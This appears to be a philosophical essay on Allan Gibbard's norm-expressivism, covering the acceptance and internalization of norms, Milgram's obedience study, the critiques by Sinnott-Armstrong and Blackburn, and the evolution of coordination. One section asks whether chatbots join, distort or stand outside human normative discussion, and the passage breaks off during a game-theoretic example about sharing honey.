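# Norms as evolved coordination devices, and AI systems as participants in normative discussion

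## Gibbard's theory and the question about artificial speakers

In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), the philosopher Allan Gibbard argues that when people call an action wrong, a belief unreasonable or a feeling justified, they are voicing norms they accept, where a norm is a rule that permits, requires or forbids something. He conjectures that humans evolved the capacity to accept norms because it helped them coordinate, and that they do much of this coordinating by talking. Morris (2010), in a critical notice of the book titled *On the Importance of Conversation*, highlights Gibbard's remark that conversation is "far more than a carrier of information", because people also use it to work out how to live.

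People now ask chatbots whether they were right to be angry with a sister, or whether a colleague treated them fairly, and the chatbots reply using ordinary words like "ought" and "fair". If Gibbard is right that such talk helps people coordinate, a machine that produces it might join the coordination, distort it, or play no part in it. We need some of his theory to tell which.

### When resentment is warranted

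A normative judgment is a judgment about what someone ought to do, think or feel, or what it would make sense for them to. In his Berkeley lectures, *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, Gibbard (2006) gave the example of a man who is hoping for a piece of cake when a friend takes it. The man feels resentful, then reflects that the friend had as much right to the cake as he did, so there is nothing to resent. The feeling may then fade. If it doesn't, and he complains, the others at the table may correct him.

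In this episode, who ate the cake, what the man felt and how the others reacted are plain facts. The judgment that his resentment is unwarranted seems to be different, because two guests could agree on all of those facts and still disagree about it. Gibbard takes the general point from G. E. Moore, the Cambridge philosopher who argued in 1903 that no description in the terms of natural science settles a moral question. The guest who is wrong about the resentment may know all the natural facts, understand the concepts and reason without logical error.

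Philosophers dispute how much follows from this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* sets out one reply. Water was H2O even when competent speakers could doubt it, so wrongness might likewise turn out to be a natural property that no definition reveals. This is a good reply to anyone who concludes that there are special non-natural properties. It is a weaker objection to Gibbard's theory, which is about what normative words mean, because "water" and "H2O" do differ in meaning.

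The cake case also shows the link between talk and feeling that Gibbard relies on. He speculates that natural selection favoured people who could bring their emotions under the control of shared, spoken judgments, since someone who keeps acting on groundless resentment tends to suffer for it. How often talk has this effect is an empirical question. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whom Gibbard discusses at the start of the same lecture, holds that people mostly reach moral verdicts by quick emotional intuition and construct their reasons afterwards, as a lawyer would for a client. Gibbard doesn't deny that this describes a great deal of moral life. Haidt concedes that reasoning sometimes works, for instance when people have time and no verdict to defend. The diner in the cake case has already complained aloud and so has a verdict to defend, which is perhaps why it takes the rest of the table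 to change his mind.

### Expressing and describing

A theatregoer can make his dislike of a play known by saying "I dislike this play" or by booing. The statement describes his attitude, so it is true or false. A boo can't be false because it describes nothing, though it is insincere if he enjoyed the play.

A subjectivist thinks that "lying is wrong" works like "I disapprove of lying", in that the speaker reports his own attitude. An expressivist thinks it works more like booing, which voices an attitude without saying that the speaker has it. Subjectivism has trouble explaining disagreement. Gibbard (2009), in *Evolving Moral Knowledge*, considers a guest who announces "I must go." The host can agree that the guest plans to go and still reject the claim that he must. So the guest was not simply reporting his plan, because then the host would have had nothing left to reject.

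Norm-expressivism is Gibbard's version of expressivism. In its first and simplest form, to think something rational is to accept norms that permit it, and to call it rational is to express that acceptance. Calling it irrational expresses acceptance of norms that forbid it. "Rational" is used broadly, close to "warranted" or "makes sense", and applies to beliefs and feelings as well as actions. By a norm Gibbard means "simply a prescription or imperative" (quoted in *Reading Gibbard, Chap 4* (2010), a blogger's notes on the book). In the cake case, the norm might be not to resent people for taking what they had an equal right to take. The guest who calls the resentment unwarranted expresses acceptance of a norm like that one, while the guest who defends it expresses acceptance of a norm that permits the resentment. They disagree without disputing any fact about the cake.

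On Gibbard's 1990 account, an act is wrong if it falls short of standards that a person in a normal state of mind would, at least on the face of it, be blameworthy for violating deliberately or negligently. A person is blameworthy if it would be rational for him to feel guilty and for others to resent him. To decide whether an act is wrong, we therefore have to decide which norms to accept for guilt and resentment, the "apt feelings" of the book's title.

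Sinnott-Armstrong (1993), in *Some Problems for Gibbard's Norm-Expressivism*, pointed out that the theory makes two separate claims. The positive claim is that normative judgments express a special state of mind, and the negative claim is that they state no normative facts. The positive claim does not entail the negative one. A mixed theorist can hold that the guest who says "unwarranted" both expresses his acceptance of a norm and ascribes a property to the resentment. Sinnott-Armstrong objected that Gibbard's arguments work only against theorists who leave expression out. The objection is fair as far as the book's opening arguments go, but it matters less for the question about machines, which needs only the positive claim. Someone who believes in normative facts can still ask whether a chatbot that produces the sentence "your resentment is unwarranted" has any state of mind for the sentence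 to express.

Gibbard recognized that the simple formula needed revision. People often judge that something is warranted without having a definite set of norms in mind. They also use normative words inside longer sentences, for example after "if", without endorsing anything. He therefore rebuilt the account around fact-norm worlds, each of which pairs a complete way the facts might be with a complete system of norms. A normative judgment rules out some of these pairs. The simple formula is still the right place to start, because Gibbard developed the more elaborate account to solve its problems.

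### From emotivism to plans

Gibbard's theory descends from emotivism, which A. J. Ayer in Britain and C. L. Stevenson in the United States developed in the 1930s and 1940s. Emotivists held that moral words serve mainly to express feelings and arouse similar ones in others, so that calling a person virtuous is something like cheering for him. One of Ayer's reasons came from logical positivism, which counted a statement of fact as meaningful only if experience could bear on it. Moral claims failed that test, but this did not matter if they were never statements of fact. Emotivism later lost ground, mainly because it explained moral argument poorly. Gibbard also had a personal connection to emotivism, since he regularly taught a survey course at Michigan that Stevenson had started.

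Gibbard changed the state of mind that a normative judgment is said to express. Emotivists tie the judgment to a feeling, but a man can feel a flash of resentment while judging that he has no cause for it. An emotivist can say that the man disapproves of his own resentment, which adds a second feeling. Gibbard replaces that second feeling with a norm the man accepts, which he can state, defend to others and give up in response to their arguments.

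In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), Gibbard replaced the acceptance of norms with something like planning. Gibbard (2009), in *Concepts of Concepts as Normative*, illustrates the change with the judgment that belief in natural selection is warranted on today's evidence but would not have been on the evidence available to David Hume in the eighteenth century. Roughly, whoever makes this judgment expresses a plan to believe in natural selection given today's evidence, but no such plan given Hume's. Gibbard uses "plan" more broadly than usual. His stock example is a binge drinker who knows he will get drunk on Saturday but still, in the relevant sense, plans not to drink. Gibbard admits that plans for feelings stretch the word further, because nobody chooses what to feel.

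Gibbard also softened his claim that normative judgments are not beliefs. He insisted on it in 1990, but he later recalled that by 2003 he was no longer clear what it meant, given that people can agree and disagree with such judgments and put them in ordinary declarative sentences. *Meaning and Normativity* (2012) then extended his approach to meaning, on the hypothesis that questions about what a word means are questions about how one ought to use it.

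Philosophers are still debating Gibbard's programme. A 2022 volume on his work includes *Weak and strong necessity modals* (Silk, 2022), a study of how "ought" differs from "must", and ends with Gibbard's replies to his commentators. In the same volume Simon Blackburn, a fellow expressivist who shares most of Gibbard's view of moral language, challenges his psychology. Blackburn argues that people can doubt their own emotional reactions without a special faculty of normative governance (the influence that norms worked out in discussion have on what people do, think and feel). He thinks ordinary self-consciousness in a social animal is enough.

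### Coordination

Coordination means matching one's actions, expectations or feelings to other people's when a mismatch would leave everyone worse off. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), and the philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), gave the idea its modern form. One of Lewis's examples is a telephone call that is cut off. Both people want to go on talking, but if both ring back they find the line engaged, and if both wait nothing happens. If each gets 1 when the call resumes and 0 when it does not, the rules "the caller rings back" and "the other person rings back" both give each person 1. Neither rule is better, but both people need to expect the same one. Lewis reported that in his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone company cut off local calls after three minutes, residents settled on the rule that the original caller rings back.

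Cooperation that requires a sacrifice has a different structure. Suppose two neighbours share a blocked drain, and clearing half of it is a burden of 3 to the neighbour who does it and a benefit of 2 to each household. If both do their half, each ends up with 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, which beats the 0 they get if neither does. But each neighbour does better by staying indoors whatever the other does, getting 2 instead of 1 if the other works and 0 instead of −1 if the other doesn't. Unlike in the telephone case, expecting the other person to follow the rule is not a sufficient reason to follow it, so something else has to hold people to the rule, such as a bad conscience or the neighbours' anger.

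The cake case is mostly like the telephone case. One household might let whoever reaches the cake first have it, while another might expect people to ask before taking the last piece. Either rule works if everybody shares it. When one diner follows the first rule and another follows the second, the taker feels innocent, the other feels wronged, and both have a worse evening. The match isn't perfect, because a slow eater has a reason to prefer the asking rule, and most real norms combine a shared interest in having some rule with a conflict over which one. Gibbard conjectures that the acceptance of norms evolved because discussion like the talk around the table brings people's expectations and feelings into line.

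### Language models as speakers

A language model is an AI system that engineers first train to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of writing. They then train it further to give answers that human raters or other models rate higher, or that better follow written guidelines. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots built on such models, and hundreds of millions of people use these chatbots every week.

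Human writing is full of normative judgments, so a system trained on it produces them fluently. A chatbot given the story of the cake will probably say whether the resentment was fair and offer some advice about the friend. Its reply has the grammatical form of a contribution to normative discussion, in which people work out together what to do, think or feel in situations that are mostly not present. On Gibbard's account, a speaker who makes such a contribution also makes a conversational demand that hearers accept the norm or justify not accepting it. Hearers can demand the same of the speaker. If he contradicts himself or never lives by what he preaches, people may stop taking him seriously.

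There are three possibilities for how a machine's part in normative discussion differs from a person's. This report introduces the three-way test, but the notions in it are Gibbard's.

- A system joins normative discussion if what it says changes which norms people accept, and if people's demands also reach the system: their reasons can change the norms it states and acts on, and it has to answer for inconsistency and for failing to do what it recommends.
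- A system distorts normative discussion if people take its sentences as a participant's and shift their norms in response, while the system escapes the pressures that tie discussion to coordination. It can contradict itself from one conversation to the next at no cost, or go on stating a norm after everyone affected has shown it to be unworkable.
- A system stands outside normative discussion if its sentences are not moves in the discussion at all. A quoted book is the model. When a guest settles the argument about the cake by reading from an etiquette manual, the guest makes the demand, and the others take up their objections with the guest or with the manual's author.

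The manual shows why influence alone can't distinguish distorting normative discussion from standing outside it. Books have greatly changed human norms, though they can't reply to objections. But when someone quotes a book, either that person or the author is accountable for what it says. In the distorting case, hearers respond as they would to a fellow participant, but nobody is accountable for the words in that way.

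A system can distort the discussion in this sense without falsehood or ill will. Even one that recommended only sensible norms would distort it if nothing people said could influence the system, as would an anonymous pamphleteer with excellent opinions. The classification also depends on how a system is used. The same model might stand outside the discussion when a speechwriter uses it to polish her own sentences, and distort it when a lonely user treats it as a friend whose judgment settles what he is justified in resenting.

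## Internalizing a norm and accepting a norm

When a guest at the table calls someone's resentment unwarranted, Gibbard thinks she is expressing her acceptance of a norm. Accepting a norm must differ from doing what it requires, because people conform to many norms they have never thought about and often fail to do what they sincerely think they should. Gibbard therefore distinguishes internalizing a norm from accepting one.

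### Norms without words

To internalize a norm, in Gibbard's sense, is to have a motivational tendency to follow a pattern, of the kind that helps people coordinate their conduct. This requires neither language nor endorsement. Someone who backs away when a colleague stands closer than usual has internalized a norm about distance, even if he doesn't notice backing away, can't say what distance he prefers, and would say that it doesn't matter.

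Animals can therefore internalize norms. In his 2022 chapter *Assessing Feelings*, Blackburn describes the bow dogs use to invite each other to play. If a coyote bows and then attacks its partner while the partner is off guard, the pack shuns it and in effect expels it. A human observer can put the pattern into words ("don't attack after bowing"), but the coyotes follow it without words.

Internalized norms differ from habits, though not sharply. A man who always puts on his left shoe first has a habit, which does nothing to coordinate his behavior with anyone else's. If each person in an office always takes the same chair, that may begin as habit too, but it has become more than that once people feel put out when a newcomer sits in the wrong one. Internalized norms also differ from appetites, such as wanting another handful of nuts, which don't depend on what other people are doing. A person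 can follow a rule without internalizing it. A driver who slows down only at speed cameras does so to avoid the fine, whereas a driver who has internalized the limit slows down on an empty road as well.

The man in the corridor has internalized a norm that he doesn't accept. The reverse also happens. Suppose a manager's colleagues persuade him that he interrupts women more often than men. He now accepts a norm against doing so and would defend it, but he interrupts again the next morning because the pattern he internalized years ago hasn't changed.

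### The obedient subject

Gibbard's main illustration is the obedience research of Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale. In the version published in 1963, Milgram told 40 men that they were taking part in a study of memory. An experimenter asked each man to give a "learner" in the next room an electric shock for every wrong answer, raising the voltage by 15 volts each time, up to 450. The learner was Milgram's accomplice and received no shocks. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall, and soon afterwards he stopped answering. When a subject hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on with a fixed series of lines, beginning with "Please continue". Of the 40 men, 26 continued to 450 volts, many of them sweating, trembling and protesting.

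On Gibbard's reading, which Sinnott-Armstrong reports in a note, an obedient subject thinks that it makes no sense to cooperate. He may accept in general that he shouldn't hurt an innocent person, that he should do what he agreed to do, and that he shouldn't be rude to a man who is competently running his own laboratory. In this situation, however, he accepts the norm against hurting people as the weightiest, and that norm forbids him to cooperate. He cooperates anyway because he is in the grip of norms of politeness and cooperation that he internalized over years of encounters in which doing as people asked was harmless. How strongly a norm moves him in the experimenter's presence can therefore differ from the weight he gives it in his judgment.

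Weakness of will usually involves an appetite overriding a person's judgment, as when someone decides he has had enough nuts and goes on eating them. Milgram's subjects had no appetite for giving shocks, and they didn't need to continue to earn their fee, because the experimenter had told them it was theirs for turning up. A social norm moved them to act against their judgment. Gibbard therefore needs more than the familiar contrast between judgment and desire to explain their behavior.

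The protests and distress are some evidence that these men accepted a norm against what they were doing. When Milgram described the experiment to people who had not taken part and asked what they would do, all of them expected to break off before the end. Predicting one's own conduct is not quite avowing a norm, but the predictions suggest what most people think the situation calls for when nobody is pressing them. Gibbard's reading probably doesn't fit every subject, though. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher have argued that many continued because they believed in the scientific project. A man who thought the research justified the pain accepted a norm that permitted him to go on, so his judgment and conduct did not conflict. Other subjects suspected that the shocks were fake. Gibbard can allow for such cases because he needs only some people who judge one way but act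 another out of politeness, and most readers will have done so in less dramatic situations.

### Avowal and governance

Gibbard defines acceptance by its effects. Accepting a norm is whatever psychic state, if any, "gives rise to this syndrome of ..." (p. 75, quoted in Sinnott-Armstrong). In medicine, a syndrome is a set of symptoms that regularly occur together, and doctors can often recognize one before they know its cause. Gibbard hasn't found the state that causes avowal and governance. He conjectures that it exists, but acknowledges with "if any" that it may not.

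To avow a norm is to put it forward as one's own view, which takes more than uttering a sentence. Sinnott-Armstrong imagines a woman, Ann, who stands in a doorway telling people to watch their heads only because her boss told her to. She issues the imperative without expressing acceptance of anything. On Gibbard's account, someone who accepts a norm is disposed to avow it in unconstrained normative discussion, where participants have relaxed their self-censorship. This disposition results from the demands for consistency that people make on one another in such discussion.

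The Milgram case shows why Gibbard needs this condition. Suppose that at 300 volts the experimenter asks the subject whether he agrees that they should carry on. The subject may well mumble that he does, partly out of the same politeness that keeps him giving the shocks. If that answer settled what he accepts, he would count as accepting the norm of obedience, and we would miss the conflict in him. His friends can find out more easily over dinner, when nothing prevents him from saying that the whole business was wrong. They can still hold him to consistency, so if one of them points out that he gave the shocks himself, he has to explain the discrepancy or admit that he acted badly.

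Sinnott-Armstrong notes that self-censorship is the only constraint Gibbard mentions, though others, such as lack of time, presumably have to be absent too. Friends can also exert pressure. A man at a table of pacifists may end up condemning all wars without having hidden anything from himself or from them. So Gibbard needs a discussion with enough pressure to make people consistent but not so much that they merely conform, and it is hard to say in general how much pressure that is.

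Governance is the influence of such talk on what people do, think and feel outside it. Gibbard reasons that talk about absent situations must have this influence when people later meet situations of the same sort, if it has the biological functions he attributes to it. In Sinnott-Armstrong's example, a group discusses famine relief and concludes that they ought to contribute, and this conclusion moves them to give when the next famine comes. Somebody who smokes for pleasure or from habit has a motive that didn't come from normative discussion, so her smoking is no sign that she accepts norms that permit it.

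Governance also affects feelings, as when the diner's resentment about the cake subsides. It is weak in Milgram's subject, where the norm against hurting people influences his feelings and protests but doesn't stop him from giving the shocks.

Sinnott-Armstrong objects that people accept norms they have never discussed, and that nobody could discuss norms that have no linguistic form, which Gibbard allows for. I think Gibbard's own distinction can answer the point about wordless norms, since people can internalize such norms without accepting them. As for norms people have never discussed, they can be disposed to avow a norm before they have any occasion to do so. In his Berkeley lectures, Gibbard also says that private thought in words, as well as conversation, controls feelings.

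### Sinnott-Armstrong's dilemma

Many philosophers hold that a normative judgment always brings some motivation with it. They call this view internalism, a name that has nothing to do with internalizing norms. Sinnott-Armstrong finds its popularity strange, because counterexamples are easy to construct. He can believe that he is free to go skydiving and have no wish to go. He can also believe that he has some reason to go, and feel no pull if he thinks that other reasons outweigh it. So internalism holds at most for judgments about what one must do, all things considered, and he thinks it fails there as well. He may believe that morality requires him to report his betting income to the tax authorities, yet have no motivation to do so if he is certain that nobody will catch him and that he won't feel guilty. He may also believe that it is irrational for him not to see a psychiatrist, yet have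 no motivation to go if he believes that he isn't worth helping.

Gibbard appears to reject this simple form of internalism, since the obedient subject acts against his own judgment, and Sinnott-Armstrong counts that in Gibbard's favour. But Gibbard then defines acceptance as the source of both avowal and governance, and governance is motivation that comes from normative discussion. Anybody who accepts a norm but has no motivation to follow it therefore has no governance, so the betting man remains a counterexample. This is true even if he reached his view by discussing tax evasion with friends. The discussion did change what he thinks, and Gibbard's definition of governance does mention thinking, but Gibbard can't use that thought as evidence of governance, because he is trying to explain what it is to think that one must do something.

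Gibbard could relax the definition of acceptance so that either avowal or governance is sufficient. Sinnott-Armstrong objects that students in his introductory philosophy classes drop their self-censorship and argue for extreme libertarianism or nihilism to see whether they can defend it consistently. They avow the position in what looks like unconstrained discussion, but they don't believe it. If avowal alone is sufficient, Gibbard's theory also loses the link to motivation that set it apart from descriptivism. A descriptivist, who thinks that normative judgments state facts, can agree that a person who believes such a judgment tends to assert it. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that if acceptance implies governance, Gibbard can't account for the betting man, and if it doesn't, he has given up the core of expressivism.

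Gibbard responded in *Reply to Sinnott-Armstrong* (1993), which follows the paper in *Philosophical Studies*. The word "syndrome" in the book's definition suggests one answer. A doctor might pick out influenza as whatever infection causes a certain combination of fever, cough and aches, but a patient who carries the virus and never develops a fever still has influenza. In the same way, "whatever state gives rise to avowal and governance" could pick out a state by its usual effects and allow for cases in which something blocks them. The betting man would then be in the same state as a neighbour who reports her winnings because she thinks she must, but in him the state would fail to produce its usual motive.

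Sinnott-Armstrong raises two difficulties for this reading in a note. The first is what makes acceptance the same state when its effects are missing, and how anyone could tell that a person was in it. In influenza, the virus makes it the same state, and for acceptance it would have to be some condition that psychologists could in principle identify. The betting man does at least avow the norm, which is some evidence that he accepts it. The second difficulty is that descriptivists can agree that normative beliefs usually motivate people.

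That is true, but Gibbard and the descriptivist still disagree. For a descriptivist, a belief is normative because of the fact it is about, whether or not it motivates anyone, so a whole community could hold normative beliefs that never influence what anyone does or feels. Gibbard has to deny that those people accept norms at all. Understood this way, his theory can accommodate the betting man without becoming a form of descriptivism, but it depends on there being a single state behind the syndrome, and nobody has yet found one.

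Gibbard could also question the example. On his 1990 account, to think an act morally wrong is to accept norms for guilt and resentment, and these are primarily norms for feelings. So a man could think that morality requires him to report his winnings yet have no urge to do so. Sinnott-Armstrong stipulates that this man won't feel guilty, but the man might still resent other people who cheat, or see nothing unreasonable in a colleague's anger at him. If he has none of these reactions and never would, it is doubtful that he believes he must report the income, rather than just knowing that other people call it wrong to conceal it. Sinnott-Armstrong would presumably say that he still believes it.

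This reply makes moral judgment look oddly detached from action. Sinnott-Armstrong complains elsewhere in the paper that moral norms aren't like the rules of a car park, where one may park provided one pays. Nobody who thinks stealing is wrong supposes that he may steal as long as he feels guilty afterwards. Gibbard later connected judgment and action more closely. In his 2022 replies to commentators, he accepts the philosopher Howard Nye's proposal that judgments of moral wrongness concern the feeling of obligation people have before they act, which includes some motivation to fulfil the obligation. The betting man can still judge that he ought to have this feeling while not having it, so the reply still works, but it now leaves moral judgment less detached from action.

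The psychiatrist example is a harder test because it concerns what it is rational to do, not what it is rational to feel. But in Sinnott-Armstrong's own description, the man believes he isn't worth helping. Like the obedient subject, he accepts a norm, which tells him to go, but something else in his psychology stops him. Gibbard can fairly say that the man still has a tendency to follow the norm, even though his belief keeps him from acting on it.

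The students are a problem for Gibbard only if avowing a norm is sufficient for accepting it. A student who spends an hour defending extreme libertarianism goes home and feels no resentment at paying tax, and when a classmate asks whether he really means it, he explains that he was trying the position out. If accepting a norm normally leads a person to be governed by it as well as to avow it, this student does not accept the norms he defended. Gibbard could instead count only avowals that the speaker would stand by, but he would then have to explain standing by a norm without mentioning acceptance.

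### Whether governance needs a special state

Blackburn accepts that people govern their feelings roughly as Gibbard describes, but doubts that they need a distinctive state of norm acceptance to do it. The two discuss Gibbard's memory of young men starting to grow their hair long in the 1960s. Gibbard felt disapproval, asked himself whether there was really anything wrong with long hair on men, and answered that there wasn't. He describes the second thought as accepting a norm. Blackburn is happy with the phrase, but wants to explain the thought using only the ordinary sentiments, sympathy and social pressures that David Hume allowed himself.

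Blackburn rejects the obvious Humean explanation, which is that Gibbard disliked long hair and wanted not to dislike it. He imagines a Satan who knows that he is evil and has no desire at any level to change. Similarly, a man whose outrage at bullying depresses him and does nothing to stop the bullying might wish to be rid of the outrage while remaining convinced that bullying deserves it. Wanting to lose a feeling is therefore different from thinking it unwarranted.

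Blackburn draws instead on Hume's account of pride and on Adam Smith, who held that people absorb the attitudes of those around them until they carry an imagined impartial spectator in their minds. Suppose a rival receives a benefit I had hoped for, and I resent it. If I am half aware that an impartial spectator would see no injustice, because the rival deserved it as much as I did, I can't expect anyone to be indignant on my behalf. My resentment becomes what Blackburn calls "a social orphan", and I would be better off without it.

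Blackburn adds that this kind of self-doubt extends beyond moral feelings. Someone sees a piece of cloth as brown and wonders whether the sodium lighting is misleading him. A mother enjoys a play but suspects that it was dull and that she liked it only because her daughter was in it. People have good reason to check themselves in this way, because others act on what they say, and anyone who calls red cloth brown or recommends a tedious play is trusted less afterwards. Moral verdicts matter more than verdicts on plays, so there is more pressure to find what Hume called a common point of view. Blackburn suggests that the right reasons for a verdict are those people can offer in this common pursuit, not those that appeal only to one person's prejudices or circumstances. Given this account, he sees no further need for a faculty of normative governance.

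In reply, Gibbard concedes that his special state is an empirical conjecture, that standard psychology has no place for it, and that a reasonable person might bet against it. If the conjecture fails, philosophers will have to proceed much as Blackburn does. But Gibbard thinks that Blackburn's explanation either falls short or implicitly relies on the notion it was meant to replace. When Blackburn speaks of desires that seem not to be "appropriate" to their objects, for instance, the word seems to mean "warranted". When he speaks of a person's condition as defective, Gibbard asks what kind of defect he means. My feelings might count as defective because they would insult my friends, yet still be warranted.

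Gibbard similarly says that asking what an impartial spectator would feel is a good way to investigate whether a feeling is warranted. But it is not true by definition that whatever such a spectator feels is warranted, or that people are ashamed of the feelings they think unwarranted. Reasons that people put forward in a common pursuit can also be specious.

Gibbard seems right that Blackburn has not defined warrant. But Blackburn mainly wants to explain how creatures like us came to check our feelings, and such an explanation can succeed without a definition. Gibbard acknowledges that Blackburn could legitimately explain the phenomenon through a cluster of typical features, none of which it has by definition, and that this may be the best anyone can do if there is no special state.

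Blackburn's and Gibbard's accounts would explain the conflict in Milgram's subject in similar ways. Blackburn could say that the subject feels watched by two audiences, an experimenter who approves of his continuing and an imagined onlooker who is appalled. Gibbard would say that he accepts a norm against continuing but has internalized others that keep him going. Both agree that talk and the prospect of criticism shape what people feel. They disagree about whether a single kind of mental state is enough to explain such conflicts, and experiments on how people come to doubt their own reactions could in principle provide evidence on that question.

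### Permitting, requiring and forbidding oneself

Gibbard later recast acceptance as something like planning, but this account had trouble with permission. Suppose a traveller must choose between two equally good routes home and thinks either would be all right. If thinking that she ought to take a route is planning to take it, her belief that both are all right can't be a plan, since she isn't going to take both. In the Berkeley lectures, Gibbard answered that a person first forms preferences among the options and then, if several tie for best, simply picks one. To believe that an option is okay is to rule out preferring any alternative to it. A person ought to take an option if it is okay to take it and not okay not to. Normative judgments therefore consist of preferences and restrictions on preferences, and don't include the picking that follows.

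By 2022 Gibbard had given up the word "plan". It had helped him keep track of the logic, since a fully coherent person plans to do whatever she is convinced she must do. But the ordinary word has features he had to keep disclaiming. In his reply to the philosopher Seth Yalcin, he instead speaks of permitting, requiring and forbidding oneself. To believe that an act is permissible is to permit it to oneself, and to believe that one must do it is to require it of oneself. Judgments about other people involve imagined cases. If I think you ought to apologize, I require an apology of myself for the hypothetical case of being in exactly your situation.

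Yalcin's worry, as Gibbard understands it, is that this explains nothing, because permitting oneself to do something may just be believing that it is permissible. Gibbard compares this to an old complaint about Ayer, who held that to call a thing good is to express approval of it. If approving of something is only believing it good, Ayer's account is circular. Ayer can avoid the circle by describing approval independently, as a state that tends to make people promote the thing. Gibbard likewise describes his three states by the role they play in leading to action. A person who has settled all her uncertainties permits herself one or more options and forbids herself the rest. If she permits only one, she takes it, and if she permits several, she picks one of them.

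These terms resolve one of Sinnott-Armstrong's counterexamples. A man who thinks it permissible to go skydiving has only declined to rule it out, so we shouldn't expect him to feel a pull toward it. The terms help less with the obedient subject, who requires himself to stop but doesn't, though on the simple account a person who leaves herself only one option takes it. Gibbard says that requiring an act of oneself is one way in which a person *can* come to act, which allows for a requirement to fail under pressure from an internalized norm.

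Gibbard has also changed his account of what kind of creature could accept a norm. On his 1990 definition, accepting a norm includes a disposition to avow it in discussion, so only someone able to discuss norms could accept one. He later defines permitting and requiring oneself by their role in deciding what to do, and someone who deliberated alone and never argued with anybody could apparently do both.

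## Coordination as the evolved function of accepting norms

Gibbard gives a biological explanation of why people accept norms at all. It concerns creatures who live together and talk, although someone who deliberated alone could also permit and forbid herself things. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its evolved function is to pump, because pumping explains why selection preserved hearts. Gibbard conjectures that the evolved function of the capacity to accept norms is coordination. He proposed this in 1990 and gave a shorter version in the Berkeley lectures, where he calls it speculation.

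### Why it might pay to be moved by talk

Human ancestors depended heavily on one another. They shared food, raised children who stayed helpless for years, and looked for mates and allies among people who remembered how they had behaved. In the lectures, Gibbard says that genes multiply partly by building organisms that keep track of the world around them, including the social world. But an organism must also respond well to what it knows. An animal that knows where a lion is gains nothing if it walks up to the lion anyway. For people, responding well is often a matter of how to treat one another.

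Much of this treatment helps a person only if it fits what other people do and feel. Suppose a man borrows his neighbour's axe and breaks the handle. If he feels guilty and the neighbour is angry, he mends the axe, the anger passes, and they go on lending each other tools. If he thinks that handles just break, while the neighbour thinks he was careless, the neighbour demands amends, the man takes offence, and they stop speaking. Either view would have worked well enough if they had shared it. Because resentment inclines people to punish and guilt inclines them to make amends, people whose feelings don't fit together can lose food and allies.

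Other animals also have to coordinate, as coyotes do when they bow before playing, but they do it on the spot. People can talk about situations that aren't present. Rappaport (1994), in *On the Evolution of Morality and Religion*, attributes this to the conventional link between words and things, which lets a speaker use a word when the thing is absent, and so report, plan and promise. *Normative evolutionary pragmatics*, a talk on how linguistic communication evolved, similarly observes that people use language to coordinate activities far in the future, while other primates don't and have only simple, short-term dealings with one another. Hunters, for example, can agree at night who will get the liver of tomorrow's antelope, when nobody is hungry or holding the knife.

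Because an agreement is worthless if everyone ignores it, Gibbard concludes that selection would have favoured people who reach shared judgments in talk and then act and feel accordingly. In the 1990 book he describes a normative control system, which only humans have and which works through language, alongside an animal control system that we share with other species. The argument also bears on Sinnott-Armstrong's doubts about motivation. *Normative Judgments Motivation and Evolution* assumes that normative judgments helped people plan and cooperate by shaping their motives, and concludes that we probably evolved judgments that can move us without a further mental state. This seems plausible, since a mechanism that also needed a separate wish to do as one had agreed would have one more part that could fail.

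The cake case applies the argument to one person. If the man stays resentful even after considering that his friend had an equal right to the cake, and after the others correct him, his resentment will keep prompting him to retaliate in small ways. Gibbard suggests that in the long run this may hurt his chances of leaving descendants. People whose resentment gave way more easily would have left more descendants.

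Ball (1995), in *Gibbard's evolutionary theory of rationality and its ethical implications*, compares Gibbard with Darwin, who thought moral sentiments evolved because they promote the survival and welfare of societies. Ball reads Gibbard as treating judgments of rationality similarly, as expressions of emotional attachment to norms that arose to coordinate social life, and thinks each theory can illuminate the other. The cake case differs from Darwin's account in that the benefit goes to the man who calms down, because he keeps his friends. So the example doesn't require selection to favour some groups over others, which most theorists think happens only in unusual conditions, such as when few individuals migrate between groups and whole groups often die out.

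But the example assumes that the other people at the table already agree with one another. It better explains why one person would adapt to norms that already mesh than how those norms came to mesh. It also takes language for granted, whereas *Forever united* (Lamm, 2014) treats language and norms as having evolved together, each affecting the other. Conversation already depends on norms, such as answering when asked a question. Gibbard's argument can allow for this if the process was gradual, with slightly better talk making slightly better agreements possible, and so on.

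### Ten units and two claims

Suppose two foragers come home with ten units of honey, and each claims a share without consulting the other. If the claims add up to ten or less, each gets what he claimed. If they add up to more, the foragers quarrel and both get nothing. In their population, a person claims 5 with probability 0.6, 6 with probability 0.2 and 4 with probability 0.2.

| Claim | Probability that a person makes it | Probability that the other's claim fits | Average payoff |
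|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 4 × 1.0 = 4.0 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 5 × 0.8 = 4.0 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 |

A claim of 4 always succeeds, a claim of 5 fails only against a claim of 6, and a claim of 6 succeeds only against a claim of 4. The average payoff is (0.2 × 4) + (0.6 × 4) + (0.2 × 1.2) = 0.8 + 2.4 + 0.24 = 3.44, which is 1.56 units less than the 5 each person would get if everybody claimed 5. Of that difference, 1.4 units are lost in the 28 percent of meetings that end in a quarrel, and the rest is honey that nobody claimed.

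Selection works on differences between individuals, and no individual can move the whole population to 5, so the fact that 5 is more than 3.44 doesn't explain why selection favours agreement. People who claim 6 do much worse than the others, and as they become rarer, claiming 5 yields more than claiming 4. The population ends up claiming 5 without any discussion, so an internalized norm would be enough to produce this outcome.

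Talk matters more when the population starts with a different mix of claims. Suppose two-thirds of people always claim 4 and one-third always claim 6. Those who claim 4 always get 4, and those who claim 6 average 6 × 2/3, which is also 4. A newcomer who claims 5 succeeds only against the first group and averages 5 × 2/3, or about 3.33. The population is stuck at an average of 4 because anyone who tries the equal split alone does worse.

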